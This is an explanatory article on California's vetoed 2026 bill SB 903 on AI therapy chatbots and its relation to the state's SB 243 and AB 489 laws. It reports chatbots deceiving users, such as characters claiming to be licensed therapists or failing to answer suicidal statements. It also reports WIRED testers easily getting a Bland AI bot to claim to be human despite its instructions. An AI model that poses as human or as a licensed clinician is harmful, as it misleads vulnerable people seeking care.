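# How California's SB 903 would have extended the state's earlier laws on AI chatbots and health care

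## What SB 903 was and why it was proposed

Senate Bill 903 (SB 903) was a 2026 California bill on the use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy. Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, wrote it, and both houses of the Legislature passed it in August almost without dissent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, calling it "overly broad".

The bill had two central rules. The first would have barred people and companies from advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, meaning an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. The second would have barred anyone who provides psychotherapy, or assesses how urgently people need it, from letting AI make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, or do certain other clinical tasks without review and approval by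 a licensed professional. Other provisions covered patients' consent to AI recording, the confidentiality of therapy records, and enforcement.

The final version of SB 903 is the enrolled text of 4 September 2026, which the Legislature sent to the governor. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), a page in the California news organisation's bill database, reproduces this text along with the official analyses and votes. The bill would have added a chapter called the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act to the Business and Professions Code, the body of state law that governs licensed occupations. A 2025 Illinois law, the first in the country to prohibit AI in therapy services, has the same title. California already had two related laws from 2025: SB 243, also by Padilla, on companion chatbots, and AB 489, on AI that implies a licensed health professional is giving the care.

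### The problem its backers described

Padilla's case for the bill began with a shortage of mental health providers. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers for the population, according to the press release from his office that launched the bill, *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*. The Department of Health Care Access and Information (HCAI) estimates in its *Behavioral Health Services Act (BHSA) 2026–2030 Workforce Education and Training (WET) Plan* (2026) that in 2026 California needs about 58,856 more psychologists, clinical social workers, marriage and family therapists and professional clinical counsellors, and 4,126 more psychiatrists. The plan estimates that the widest regional gaps are in the San Joaquin Valley, at 54 percent, and the Inland Empire east of Los Angeles, at 49 percent. These figures are projections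 from data that end in 2022, not counts of vacancies, as HCAI's *Supply and Demand Modeling for California’s Behavioral Health Workforce* explains. For 2025, the model projected a shortage in all 58 counties.

Even where there are therapists, many people cannot see one. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, cites an American Psychological Association figure that 60 percent of psychologists could not accept new patients. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 903* (2026), cites a study in which nearly half of US adults with mental health needs reported some barrier to care, such as cost or stigma.

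Chatbots, by contrast, are mostly free and answer at any hour. Estimates of how many people use them for mental health advice vary. When the bill drew wide press coverage in August, CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) put the figure at one in eight teenagers and young adults. That figure came from research described in Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025), which was the first nationally representative estimate for the age group but was already out of date by August. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, about a fifth of whom had used a chatbot for this purpose. Many of them seem to do so without telling a parent or clinician, said Jonathan Cantor, one of the study's authors. OpenAI, the maker of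 ChatGPT, has disclosed that about 1.2 million of its users share thoughts of suicide in a given week, CalMatters reported.

The case for a law about advertising and licences depends on some bots presenting themselves as more than software. The August report opens with a chatbot character named "Psychologist", which describes itself as an expert in empathy and active listening. It responds to messages expressing anxiety and sadness with reassurance, questions and advice, and adds italicised stage directions about its expression softening. A disclaimer in smaller type on the same screen states that the character is AI, not a human being, and that users should treat its words as fiction.

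Padilla's office also named Therabot, Wysa, TherapyAI, TherapistGPT and Abby as "AI Therapists" that companies had begun to advertise. The Senate committee's staff placed Wysa among apps that make no medical claims, while the Assembly committee's staff described it as designed to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, an established treatment that works on unhelpful patterns of thought. These three official descriptions, all from 2026, suggest how hard it is to distinguish a wellness app from therapy.

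The committees accepted that such apps could have some value. The Assembly paper cites a small trial of Woebot, an app that gave scripted replies, in which college students who used it for two weeks had significantly lower depression and anxiety. The trial had 70 participants. The paper also reports that, across preliminary studies, therapy chatbots achieve roughly half the effect of conventional cognitive behavioural therapy, mostly among people with mild to moderate problems. Staff worried far more about adolescents and people in acute distress.

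Supporters of SB 903 cited the case of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense engagement with a chatbot on Character.ai, a service whose users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company, alleging that the chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. AB 489 now forbids claims of that kind, so the case explains the alarm behind SB 903 better than it explains the need for another law. The American Psychological Association had made a more general argument in a late 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. It wrote that licensing laws stop unqualified people from calling themselves psychologists and acting as psychologists, and that the same prohibitions should apply to chatbots.

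### How California licenses therapists

California allows several professions to practise psychotherapy, each under its own licence and statute, and a state board oversees each profession. The Board of Psychology licenses psychologists. The Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers, professional clinical counsellors and educational psychologists. Psychiatrists are doctors, so the Medical Board of California licenses them, or the Osteopathic Medical Board if they trained as osteopaths. Most of this licensing system is within the Department of Consumer Affairs, which reflects its purpose of protecting customers, who usually cannot judge a therapist's competence before treatment begins.

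To get a licence, a person completes the required education, works under supervision for a period if the profession requires it, and passes examinations. People still working toward a licence, whom the law calls associates and trainees, may see patients under a licensed supervisor, and SB 903 would have counted many of them as licensed professionals. After granting a licence, the board takes complaints from the public, investigates, and can discipline the licence holder or revoke the licence. Anyone can look up a therapist's licence and file a complaint through BreEZe, an online system that many of the boards share.

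State law makes it an offence to practise without the licence. A person who practises medicine unlicensed, which includes diagnosing or treating a mental condition, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in a county jail, or both. Separate statutes forbid anyone without a licence to practise psychology or to represent themselves as a psychologist, which makes "psychologist" a protected title.

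All of these rules were designed for people. A chatbot has no degree, no supervised hours and no licence that a board could suspend. Assembly staff described "uncertainty as to whether existing laws" on professional titles could apply to AI programs or the companies behind them. AB 489 settled part of this uncertainty in 2025, for titles and implied licences. It left open what a company may say about a chatbot that claims no licence, and how much work a licensed therapist may delegate to AI.

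### Sponsors and opponents

In Sacramento the "author" of a bill is the legislator who carries it, and a "sponsor" is an outside organisation that promotes it. SB 903 had four sponsors by the time it passed:

- the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists
- the California Psychological Association, the psychologists' professional body
- the California Behavioral Health Association, which represents provider agencies
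- the National Union of Healthcare Workers, which joined after the bill's introduction

Some Senate floor analyses list the California Board of Psychology in place of the psychologists' association. This appears to be a mistake, since the committee papers and Padilla's office name the association. The difference matters because the association speaks for the psychologists whom the board, a state regulator, regulates. Among state regulators, the Board of Registered Nursing and the Osteopathic Medical Board supported the bill. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that board's position on the July version as "support if amended".

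The two professional associations argued that AI tools work from statistical patterns and cannot reliably recognise a crisis or the subtle cues an experienced clinician picks up. They also had a professional interest in the bill. Padilla and his supporters told CalMatters that it was meant to keep AI from displacing licensed professionals as well as to protect consumers. For the union, the two aims were connected. It had recently complained to state regulators that Kaiser Permanente, a large health care company, was using an automated algorithm to sort mental health patients. Kaiser replied that its tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions.

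The main opponents were TechNet, which represents technology companies, the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Hospital Association, and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. The telehealth companies Teladoc Health and TimelyCare also opposed the bill. TechNet and the Chamber objected to its limits on clinicians, which would have applied even when clinicians kept full responsibility for a patient's care. TechNet also cited the staff shortage in every county, arguing that SB 903 would put "a clinician bottleneck in front of the intake and screening tools" that speed people into treatment. Hardly any of the opponents' published objections defended chatbots that pose as therapists.

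The hospitals and doctors wrote that licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI, because it prohibits anyone without a licence from providing or advertising the service, and that a second prohibition might interfere with the first. If they were right about existing law, much of the bill's first rule was redundant. But they were assuming that statutes written about unlicensed persons apply to a company whose software conducts the conversation, which Assembly staff had called uncertain.

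### From introduction to veto

A California bill has to pass both the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly. In each house, committees that specialise in the bill's subject hear it first and may amend it. A bill that will cost the state money then goes to an appropriations committee, which can place it on a holding list called the "suspense file" and decide later whether it proceeds. Bills often never leave this list. An earlier Padilla bill, SB 579, which would have set up a state working group on AI in mental health, stopped on the Senate's list. If a bill clears the committees, the full house votes on it. If the second house has changed the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

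SB 903 went on the suspense file in both houses and came off it both times. *CA SB903* (2026), from the legislation-tracking service LegiScan, gives the full sequence. The licensing boards expected more complaints to investigate, though only the Board of Behavioral Sciences said it could not estimate the cost.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Padilla introduces the bill | |
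| 13 April | Senate business and professions committee | 11–0 |
| 20 April | Senate privacy committee | 8–0 |
| 14 May | Senate appropriations committee | 7–0 |
| 19 May | Full Senate | 39–0 |
| 16 June | Assembly business and professions committee | 17–0 |
| 1 July | Assembly privacy committee | 14–1 |
| 13 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 13–0 |
| 30 August | Full Assembly | 74–1 |
| 31 August | Senate concurrence | 40–0 |
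| 9 September | Bill reaches the governor | |
| 30 September | Governor vetoes it | |

Public sources can mislead readers about when SB 903 was proposed and how the Assembly voted on it. A wave of coverage on 6 August presented the bill as new. So (2026), for example, wrote in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* that California "has proposed a bill". The Senate had passed it eleven weeks earlier, and by 6 August it was waiting in the Assembly's appropriations committee. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, the press release on final passage from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, gives the Assembly vote as 71 to 4. The official roll call shows 74 to 1, with Assemblymember Carl DeMaio casting the only vote against. It also shows four members not voting, which may be where the 4 came from.

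Legislators amended the bill on 7 April, 8 June, 2 July and 21 August. As introduced, it would have barred anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducted it, and the Department of Consumer Affairs could have imposed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Neither provision is in the enrolled text. Senate staff still included the original ban in the summary of their analysis after the veto, so readers who rely on that summary will think the bill Newsom vetoed was stricter than it was.

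The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it rarely does, according to GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026). SB 903 had passed both houses with well over two-thirds of the vote. The last entry in the bill's history, dated the day of the veto, lists the governor's decision as awaiting consideration in the Senate.

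## What the 2025 companion chatbot law requires

Newsom signed SB 243, Padilla's earlier chatbot law, on 13 October 2025. It had been in force for less than three weeks when Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, SB 243 was one of the first US laws on companion chatbots, alongside one from New York, and the first with protections tailored to minors.

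The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) adds six sections to the Business and Professions Code, numbered 22601 to 22606. It imposes duties on each "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, this includes businesses that did not develop the chatbot. A start-up that rents a large company's AI model and gives it a name and a personality is therefore an operator.

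### Which products count as companion chatbots

A product must meet every element of the definition. It must be an AI system, which the law defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. It must have a natural language interface, so that people can type or speak to it in ordinary sentences. It must also give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

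Most of the difficulty is in that last element. The law does not define "social needs" or "relationship", and it is unclear whether human traits and a lasting relationship are both required or are only examples of how a chatbot might meet social needs. Because the definition uses the word "capable", the test is what the chatbot can do, regardless of what the company designed it for or how a particular customer uses it.

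The law then makes three exceptions:

- a bot used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- a video game character that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, that does not sustain a relationship and is unlikely to produce emotional responses in the user

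The law has no exception for health care. The phrase "mental health" appears once, in the video game exception, which does not cover a game character that can discuss the subject.

A character app such as Character.ai most clearly fits the definition. Its characters have names and personalities, and users return to them for months. The character called "Psychologist" is a companion chatbot for the same reasons as one that plays a girlfriend or a pirate.

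A customer service bot falls outside the definition if it does nothing else. While SB 243 was still a bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that it could cover a chatbot with a mainly business purpose if people could also use it for companionship. One of the firm's examples was the "study buddy" on some learning platforms, which gives students emotional encouragement and keeps up a dialogue with them. The word "only" in the first exception supports this reading.

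It is less clear whether SB 243 covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. People use them largely for productivity work but also confide in them, so the first exception probably does not apply. A different 2025 bill, AB 1064, defined a companion chatbot by three behaviours: remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Assembly staff wrote in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) that this definition included general-purpose chatbots that simulate lasting relationships, and gave a version of ChatGPT as an example. SB 243 has no such list of behaviours, and a chatbot's capability is enough for it to qualify. The law therefore probably covers an assistant that remembers its users and converses warmly, though the text does not settle the point.

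Structured self-help apps are the group least clearly covered by SB 243, and they matter most for a law about therapy. Woebot chose from scripted replies. It is debatable whether these were "adaptive" and whether teaching someone to question unhelpful thoughts meets a social need. Woebot's consumer app, which had about 1.5 million users, closed in 2025, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 903. Newer apps hold freer conversations. Headspace, a meditation company, has a mental health chatbot called Ebb. Headspace's chief executive, Tom Pickett, welcomed SB 243 as a "reasonable balance" in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) and hoped it would raise standards for competitors without the right protocols. His opinion is a commercial one and does not establish that the law covers Ebb.

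The definition therefore depends on companionship, regardless of clinical content. An app that guides users through a fixed course of cognitive behavioural exercises may fall outside SB 243 because it resembles treatment more than friendship. SB 903 used the same definition for its advertising ban, so it would have been unclear whether the ban covered such an app.

### What operators must do, and when

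Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial and not human, but only if it would mislead a reasonable person into believing it is human. The notice must be "clear and conspicuous". For adults, the law does not specify when the notice must appear or require the operator to repeat it.

An earlier draft of the law was stricter. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 version, describes a requirement to notify users before any interaction and every three hours during long ones. That version would also have required operators to take reasonable steps against manipulating users' emotions to keep them engaged. The final law has no rule on engagement and keeps the three-hour reminder only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. Child safety advocates told Axios that the "reasonable person" test was vague and would invite disputes. In a dispute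 over the "Psychologist" character, for example, the operator could argue that the small on-screen disclaimer leaves no reasonable person misled, and a user could reply that a character who claims to listen actively, and whose expression softens, has the opposite effect.

An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. This duty applies regardless of the user's age or whether anyone is misled. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line, whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

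The duty to have a protocol covers what the chatbot produces and the referral, which is narrower than official summaries suggest. Newsom described SB 243 as requiring protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation that users express, and Assembly staff later used the same words. In the law, that wording appears only in the list of things an operator must report to the state. An operator can hardly make referrals without some way to detect suicidal messages, but the law sets no standard for how many it must detect.

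If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it has three more duties:

- tell the user that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled
- remind the user at least every three hours, by default, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct

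Advocates objected to the word "knows", because a company that does not check ages can say it did not know. The sexual content rule covers only images and direct encouragement, so sexual role play in text could fall outside it. Padilla tried to tighten this rule in 2026 with SB 300, which would have covered all sexually explicit material and replaced "reasonable measures" with a plain duty to prevent it. An industry coalition that included TechNet responded that nobody had yet had a chance to see the original law work, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026). The bill went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). A separate 2026 law, SB 1119, will soon replace the three duties with broader rules for children.

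The law also requires a notice, visible to users of all ages, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The notice must appear on the app, the website or any other format used to access the platform.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols on suicidal ideation. It may not identify users, and the office will post data from the reports online. Operators must measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods", which the law does not define. The reports will give the public its first regular count of referrals, but a rise will be hard to interpret because it could reflect more people in distress, better detection or more users. The law also does not require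 operators to report what happened after a referral.

SB 243 also lets a person whom a violation injures sue the operator.

### The stricter bill Newsom vetoed on the same day

SB 243 lets children use companion chatbots but attaches conditions. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have prohibited operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. According to the bill text reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), this behaviour included encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexually explicit interactions, and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. It also included offering a child mental health therapy without the direct supervision of a licensed or credentialed professional.

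Newsday (2025) reported that Newsom vetoed AB 1064 hours after signing SB 243. In his veto message, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using these products. He also wrote that adolescents needed to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work with the Legislature on another bill the following year that would build on SB 243.

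His concern followed from the wording, because a company can take precautions against a bad response but can hardly show that a general-purpose model could never produce one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and other opponents gave the example of weight loss tips, which are harmless to most people but could encourage someone with an eating disorder. The model would have no information about the disorder unless the user mentioned it. Bauer-Kahan maintained that AB 1064 would still have allowed educational tools and other beneficial uses.

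Of the two bills, only AB 1064 had a rule about chatbots that offer therapy, and that rule would have protected only children. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243, which left California with a companion chatbot law that does not mention therapy. This consequence of the veto drew little attention at the time.

### What SB 243 leaves alone

SB 243 regulates disclosure and crisis response. It requires a notice that the chatbot is not human but does not otherwise restrict what a chatbot may call itself, so a chatbot can give that notice and still present itself as a therapist, for example by saying "I am an AI therapist." The law also does not prevent a chatbot from diagnosing depression or working through a treatment plan, and it sets no standard for the quality of the chatbot's advice.

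In their analysis of SB 903, Assembly staff cited a Texas lawsuit involving a 17-year-old boy with autism. According to the complaint, he told a psychologist character on Character.ai about a conflict with his parents, and it replied that it was as if his entire childhood had been robbed from him. If SB 243 had applied and the company had known his age, it would have had to remind him every three hours that the character was artificial, but it would not have had to stop presenting the character as a psychologist or change what it said about his parents.

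SB 243 gives adults fewer protections than minors. Suppose a 40-year-old woman in Fresno has felt low for months, cannot find a therapist with an opening, and asks the "Psychologist" character for help with depression. The table shows how SB 243 alone applies to the chatbot's operator.

| Stage | The operator must | The operator need not |
|---|---|---|
| Before she opens the app | Maintain a suicide and self-harm protocol and publish its details | Consult a clinician, or test whether the character helps people with depression |
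| She opens the app | Show the notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors; tell her the character is AI if it would mislead a reasonable person | Tell her that the character has no licence or training |
| She describes her symptoms | Nothing further | Suggest a doctor, check the advice she gets, or ask whether she has thought of suicide |
| She keeps talking for four hours | Nothing further | Remind her to take a break or that the character is AI |
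| She mentions suicidal thoughts | Refer her to a crisis service and apply the protocol | End the conversation, bring in a human, or contact anyone on her behalf |
| The following year | Count the referral in its annual report, once reporting has begun | Find out what happened to her |

The law requires an operator to refer a user to human help only when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot may keep advising the user after the referral. Depression alone does not trigger any duty, so someone with severe depression who never mentions suicidal thoughts or self-harm could use the chatbot every day for a year without the operator having to refer them.

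The Senate privacy committee's April 2026 analysis of SB 903 was referring to this kind of product when it noted concerns that many mental health chatbots were "operating in a legal gray area" despite recent legislation. SB 243 does not make such products lawful, because under Section 22606 the law's duties add to those under other laws and do not relieve an operator of any of them. Whether the woman's chatbot may be called "Psychologist" therefore depends on the statutes that protect professional titles and on AB 489, which applied them to AI.

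## What the 2025 law on implied health licences forbids

California's licensing statutes restrict the work unlicensed people may do and the titles they may use. The clinician Ben Caldwell, in *Therapy and coaching* (2024), calls these restrictions "practice protection" and "title protection". Practice protection applies whatever a person calls the work, so a life coach who treats a client's depression without a licence breaks the law even if he never uses the word "therapy". Title protection applies to the words themselves, so a person can violate it without treating anyone. AB 489 extended title protection, but not practice protection, to AI systems.

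### The older statutes and why they might not cover software

The broadest practice rule is the ban on unlicensed medicine in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 2052*. It also applies to people who only advertise that they treat the sick, but not to those whose own licence allows the work, such as psychologists. Anyone who aids or abets the offence faces the same punishment.

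Section 2903 forbids practising psychology without a licence. It defines practising as giving or offering any service that applies psychological principles and methods, including counselling and psychotherapy, to understanding, predicting and influencing behaviour. Section 4999.30 forbids practising or advertising professional clinical counselling without a licence. Under section 4999.13, a person practises that profession merely by offering the service, or claiming to be able to perform it, for payment of any kind, including donations.

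Read literally, these definitions could cover a lot of ordinary conversation. Caldwell points out that states aren't interested in prosecuting hairdressers and bartenders for using a little psychology. He says they tend to ask whether someone is assessing, diagnosing or treating mental illness. An unlicensed man who charged clients for treating their depression would plainly be breaking the law by that standard.

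The older statutes are harder to apply when software does the same thing, because each restricts what a "person" may do. *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the older title rules as explicitly covering only individuals and corporations that misrepresent themselves as medical providers. A company that advertised itself as a psychology practice would therefore have been breaking the law. But with a chatbot, the claim usually appears in the software's output rather than in the company's description of itself, and the older statutes do not explicitly treat that output as the company's own words. Some of their wording also fits only human beings. For example, Section 4980, on marriage and family therapists, forbids the use of certain letters "following the person's name".

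There was also a reasonable argument that the old law was enough. In January 2025 the state's Attorney General issued an advisory on AI in health care, stating that only humans can hold medical licences and that California law does not allow anyone to delegate the practice of medicine to AI. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the last Assembly staff analysis of AB 489, quotes the advisory and accepts that a lawyer could already attack AI impersonation as an unfair business practice or as unlicensed medicine. It presents AB 489 as a way to make this explicit, so that companies would know how to comply and regulators would know what they could enforce.

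### The two prohibitions in AB 489

Assemblymember Mia Bonta, a Democrat from Oakland who chairs the Assembly Health Committee, wrote AB 489. The California Medical Association and the service workers' union SEIU California sponsored it. According to the Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), the bill would ensure that licensing boards and law enforcement could "enforce title protections" when AI systems misrepresent themselves as nurses, doctors or psychologists. Bonta argued that consumers who use a "nurse advice" telephone line or chat box should be able to trust that a licensed human nurse is answering.

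The Assembly passed the bill 79 to 0 in June 2025, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 489* (2025) lists no opponents. The bill's supporters included Kaiser Permanente and the company Hippocratic AI. The doctors' association backed this limit on what AI may call itself, but a year later it opposed SB 903, which would also have limited how clinicians use AI.

Newsom signed AB 489 on 11 October 2025, two days before SB 243, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) adds only two sections to the Business and Professions Code. Section 4999.8 contains definitions. Section 4999.9 contains two prohibitions, which work differently:

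- **The title rule.** Many existing provisions forbid people without a licence to use "specified terms, letters, or phrases" that indicate or imply that they have one. AB 489 makes those provisions enforceable against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses such words in its "advertising or functionality".
- **The impersonation rule.** An AI system's advertising or functionality may not use any term, letter or phrase that indicates or implies that its care, advice, reports or assessments come from "a natural person" with a health care licence. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company.

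The title rule uses the lists of reserved words in the older statutes rather than creating a new one, so its effect depends on what each statute reserves. It applies only those statutes' rules about words. Section 2052's ban on treating people without a licence and the ban on practising psychology without one do not depend on particular terms, so AB 489 does not expressly extend either ban to AI.

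A chatbot could break the impersonation rule without using a protected title, for example by claiming to have trained at a Los Angeles hospital and seen patients for twenty years. But the rule applies only if the chatbot implies that a licensed human is giving the advice, and a chatbot that makes clear it is software does not imply that.

Both rules cover every profession that the state licenses or regulates under the health care division of the code. They do not depend on SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so they also apply to a hospital's symptom checker or an insurer's telephone line. AB 3030, the 2024 disclaimer law, covers only messages from clinics and similar providers.

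"Develops or deploys" covers both the company that builds a chatbot and the clinic that puts the chatbot on its website. It is less clear how the law applies when a start-up rents a general-purpose AI model and gives it the name and manner of a psychologist. The start-up deploys a system that uses a protected title, but the company that made the underlying model could argue that its product uses no title until a customer adds one.

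Section 4999.9 does not require proof that a company meant to deceive anyone, or that a user believed the claim. It has no exception for fiction, and a disclaimer is not a defence in itself. A disclaimer could still matter under the impersonation rule, since a court would have to decide what the whole screen implied. The California Psychological Association had told the Assembly privacy committee about a character with a small on-screen notice to treat its words as fiction. The association called the notice "not enough". Psychologists who tested the character found that it failed to respond appropriately to suicidal statements and threats of violence.

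### What "functionality" adds to advertising

Advertising is what a company tells the public about its product, for example on its website or in an app store. The law does not define "functionality", but the word ordinarily means what a product does when someone uses it. A chatbot produces language, so the word covers its replies and very probably the name and greeting that users see.

Without it, AB 489 would have missed the case that most worried committee staff. They described a Character.ai character called "Therapist" that opened conversations by claiming to be a licensed and certified counsellor trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. A company could keep such claims out of its advertising and still have a bot that made them to each new user.

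The law is harder to apply to replies that nobody scripted. A language model may generate a claim to be licensed when a user asks whether it is a real doctor, or during a role play. AB 489 does not distinguish between words that a company writes and words that its model generates, so an unscripted claim seems to count. If a user asks the bot to pretend to be her psychologist, the operator can argue that she knew it was a pretence. That is a good defence under the impersonation rule but a weaker one under the title rule, which applies to the use of the word.

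Pretending to be human does not by itself break AB 489. Committee staff described WIRED magazine's test of a customer service bot from the company Bland AI, in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot's instructions were to disclose that it was AI, but the testers easily got it to claim to be human. A bot that posed as the office's human receptionist would not break the law, because a receptionist needs no health care licence, but it would break the law if it then advised the patient about a mole as though it were a nurse.

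Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a popular product could lead to many violations. Some Character.ai characters have had more than a million conversations.

### Which titles the law reserves

Committee staff opened their analysis of AB 489 by listing "therapist" with "doctor" and "nurse" among the titles that people may not claim unless they have trained and qualified. The mental health statutes, however, list only some everyday words.

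| Word or title | Reserved to licence holders? | Section |
|---|---|---|
| "Psychologist", "psychology", "psychological" | Yes | 2902 |
| "Psychotherapist", "psychotherapy" | Yes | 2902 |
| "Licensed professional clinical counselor", "professional clinical counselor", "LPCC" | Yes | 4999.82 |
| "Marital consultant", "family consultant", "L.M.F.T." | Yes, along with "similar titles" | 4980 |
| "Doctor", "Dr." | Depends on the context | 2054 |
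| "Counselor" alone | Not listed, but a general clause may cover it | 4999.82 |
| "Therapist" alone | Not listed | None of these |

"Psychologist" is the clearest case. Under section 2902, people represent themselves as psychologists when they use any title or description of services that contains one of ten words and phrases, including "psychotherapist" and "psychotherapy". Other professions seem to have more freedom to use those two words. A separate exemption lets them do psychological work if they avoid certain titles, and in the *2017 California Code* those titles include "psychologist" but not "psychotherapist". The exemption doesn't cover a chatbot company, because the company doesn't belong to any of the exempt professions.

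Section 2902 also covers anyone who claims to be trained, experienced or expert in psychology, whatever words they use. AB 489 may not extend this part to AI, because its title rule applies only to prohibitions on "specified" terms. A bot that claims expertise in psychology is therefore less likely to break the law than one that calls itself a psychologist.

"Counselor" on its own is not a protected title. Section 4999.82 lists four versions of the full professional title, then adds a general ban on words that "may reasonably be confused" with them. Section 4999.22 allows qualified people to do psychosocial work if they do not use the words "licensed professional clinical counselor" or claim to hold that licence, and the counselling law does not apply to clergy who counsel as part of their pastoral duties. Applying the general ban to AI is open to the same objection as before, because the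 ban does not specify any terms.

The word "therapist" on its own appears on none of the lists. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Who Are the Board's Licensees?* names the four professions the board licenses, and the nearest title is "Licensed Marriage and Family Therapist". Section 4980 covers "similar titles" to "marital consultant" and "family consultant". A regulator could argue that "therapist" is one of these, but "family therapist" fits much better than "therapist", a word that physical and occupational therapists also use.

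The law reserves the title "Psychologist", so a platform that offers the chatbot character of that name in California is probably breaking the title rule. The case against the platform would be much weaker if it changed only the character's name, to "Therapist".

### Four statements by a chatbot

Suppose that a mental health chatbot makes each of the following statements to an adult in California, and that no licensed professional is involved.

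| Statement | Position under existing law |
|---|---|
| "I am a licensed psychologist" | Clearly prohibited |
| "I am Dr Lee" | Arguable, and probably prohibited in a mental health app |
| "I am an AI therapist and have no licence" | Free under AB 489, on the most natural reading |
| "I can treat your anxiety" | Free under AB 489, arguable under the older practice statutes |

A chatbot that claims to be a licensed psychologist breaks both rules. "Psychologist" is a protected title, and because only a human can hold the licence, the claim also implies that a licensed human is giving the advice. "I am a licensed therapist" would also be unlawful. "Therapist" is not a protected title, but the word "licensed" is enough to break the impersonation rule. Sewell Setzer's mother alleged in her lawsuit that a chatbot had made this kind of claim.

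Whether the name "Dr Lee" is allowed depends on section 2054, which restricts the use of "doctor" and "Dr." People without a medical certificate may not use either word on a sign, business card or letterhead, or in an advertisement. Nor may they use either in a health care setting in a way that would lead a reasonable patient to conclude that they are licensed physicians. The section exempts people whose title has nothing to do with a claim to practise medicine, so a history tutor may be called Dr Lee.

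In September 2025 a federal judge rejected a free speech challenge to section 2054 by nurse practitioners who wanted to call themselves "Dr", according to SimasGovLaw's *Update on Palmer v. Bonta*. If a licensed nurse practitioner may not use the title with patients, a software company will struggle to defend it for a chatbot that discusses their symptoms. The company's best arguments would be that a phone app is not a "health care setting" and that no reasonable patient would mistake a labelled chatbot for a physician. The second argument matters more under the impersonation rule, because a title and surname alone suggest a human doctor.

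The AI therapist with no licence avoids both rules, because it uses no listed title and says it is neither human nor licensed. SB 903's advertising ban was aimed at claims of this kind. It is less certain that a bot calling itself an "AI psychologist" with no licence would avoid both rules. A human who said that would break section 2903, which forbids unlicensed people to represent themselves as psychologists at all. However, AB 489 applies only those provisions that forbid words used "to indicate or imply possession of a license", and the company could argue that a bot which denies having a licence does not imply that it has one.

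A chatbot that says "I can treat your anxiety" uses no title and does not claim to be human, so AB 489 does not apply. The older practice statutes might apply. Section 2052 forbids unlicensed people to treat a mental condition or to advertise that they treat the sick, and the counselling statute covers offers to provide counselling for payment. A human who made the same offer to someone with an anxiety disorder, and charged for it, would need a licence, but making it to someone nervous about an exam would be closer to coaching. It is still unclear whether these statutes apply to software and, if the app is free, whether anyone is paying for the service. The company could also face a claim for false advertising, but the state would have to show that the statement was untrue or misleading.

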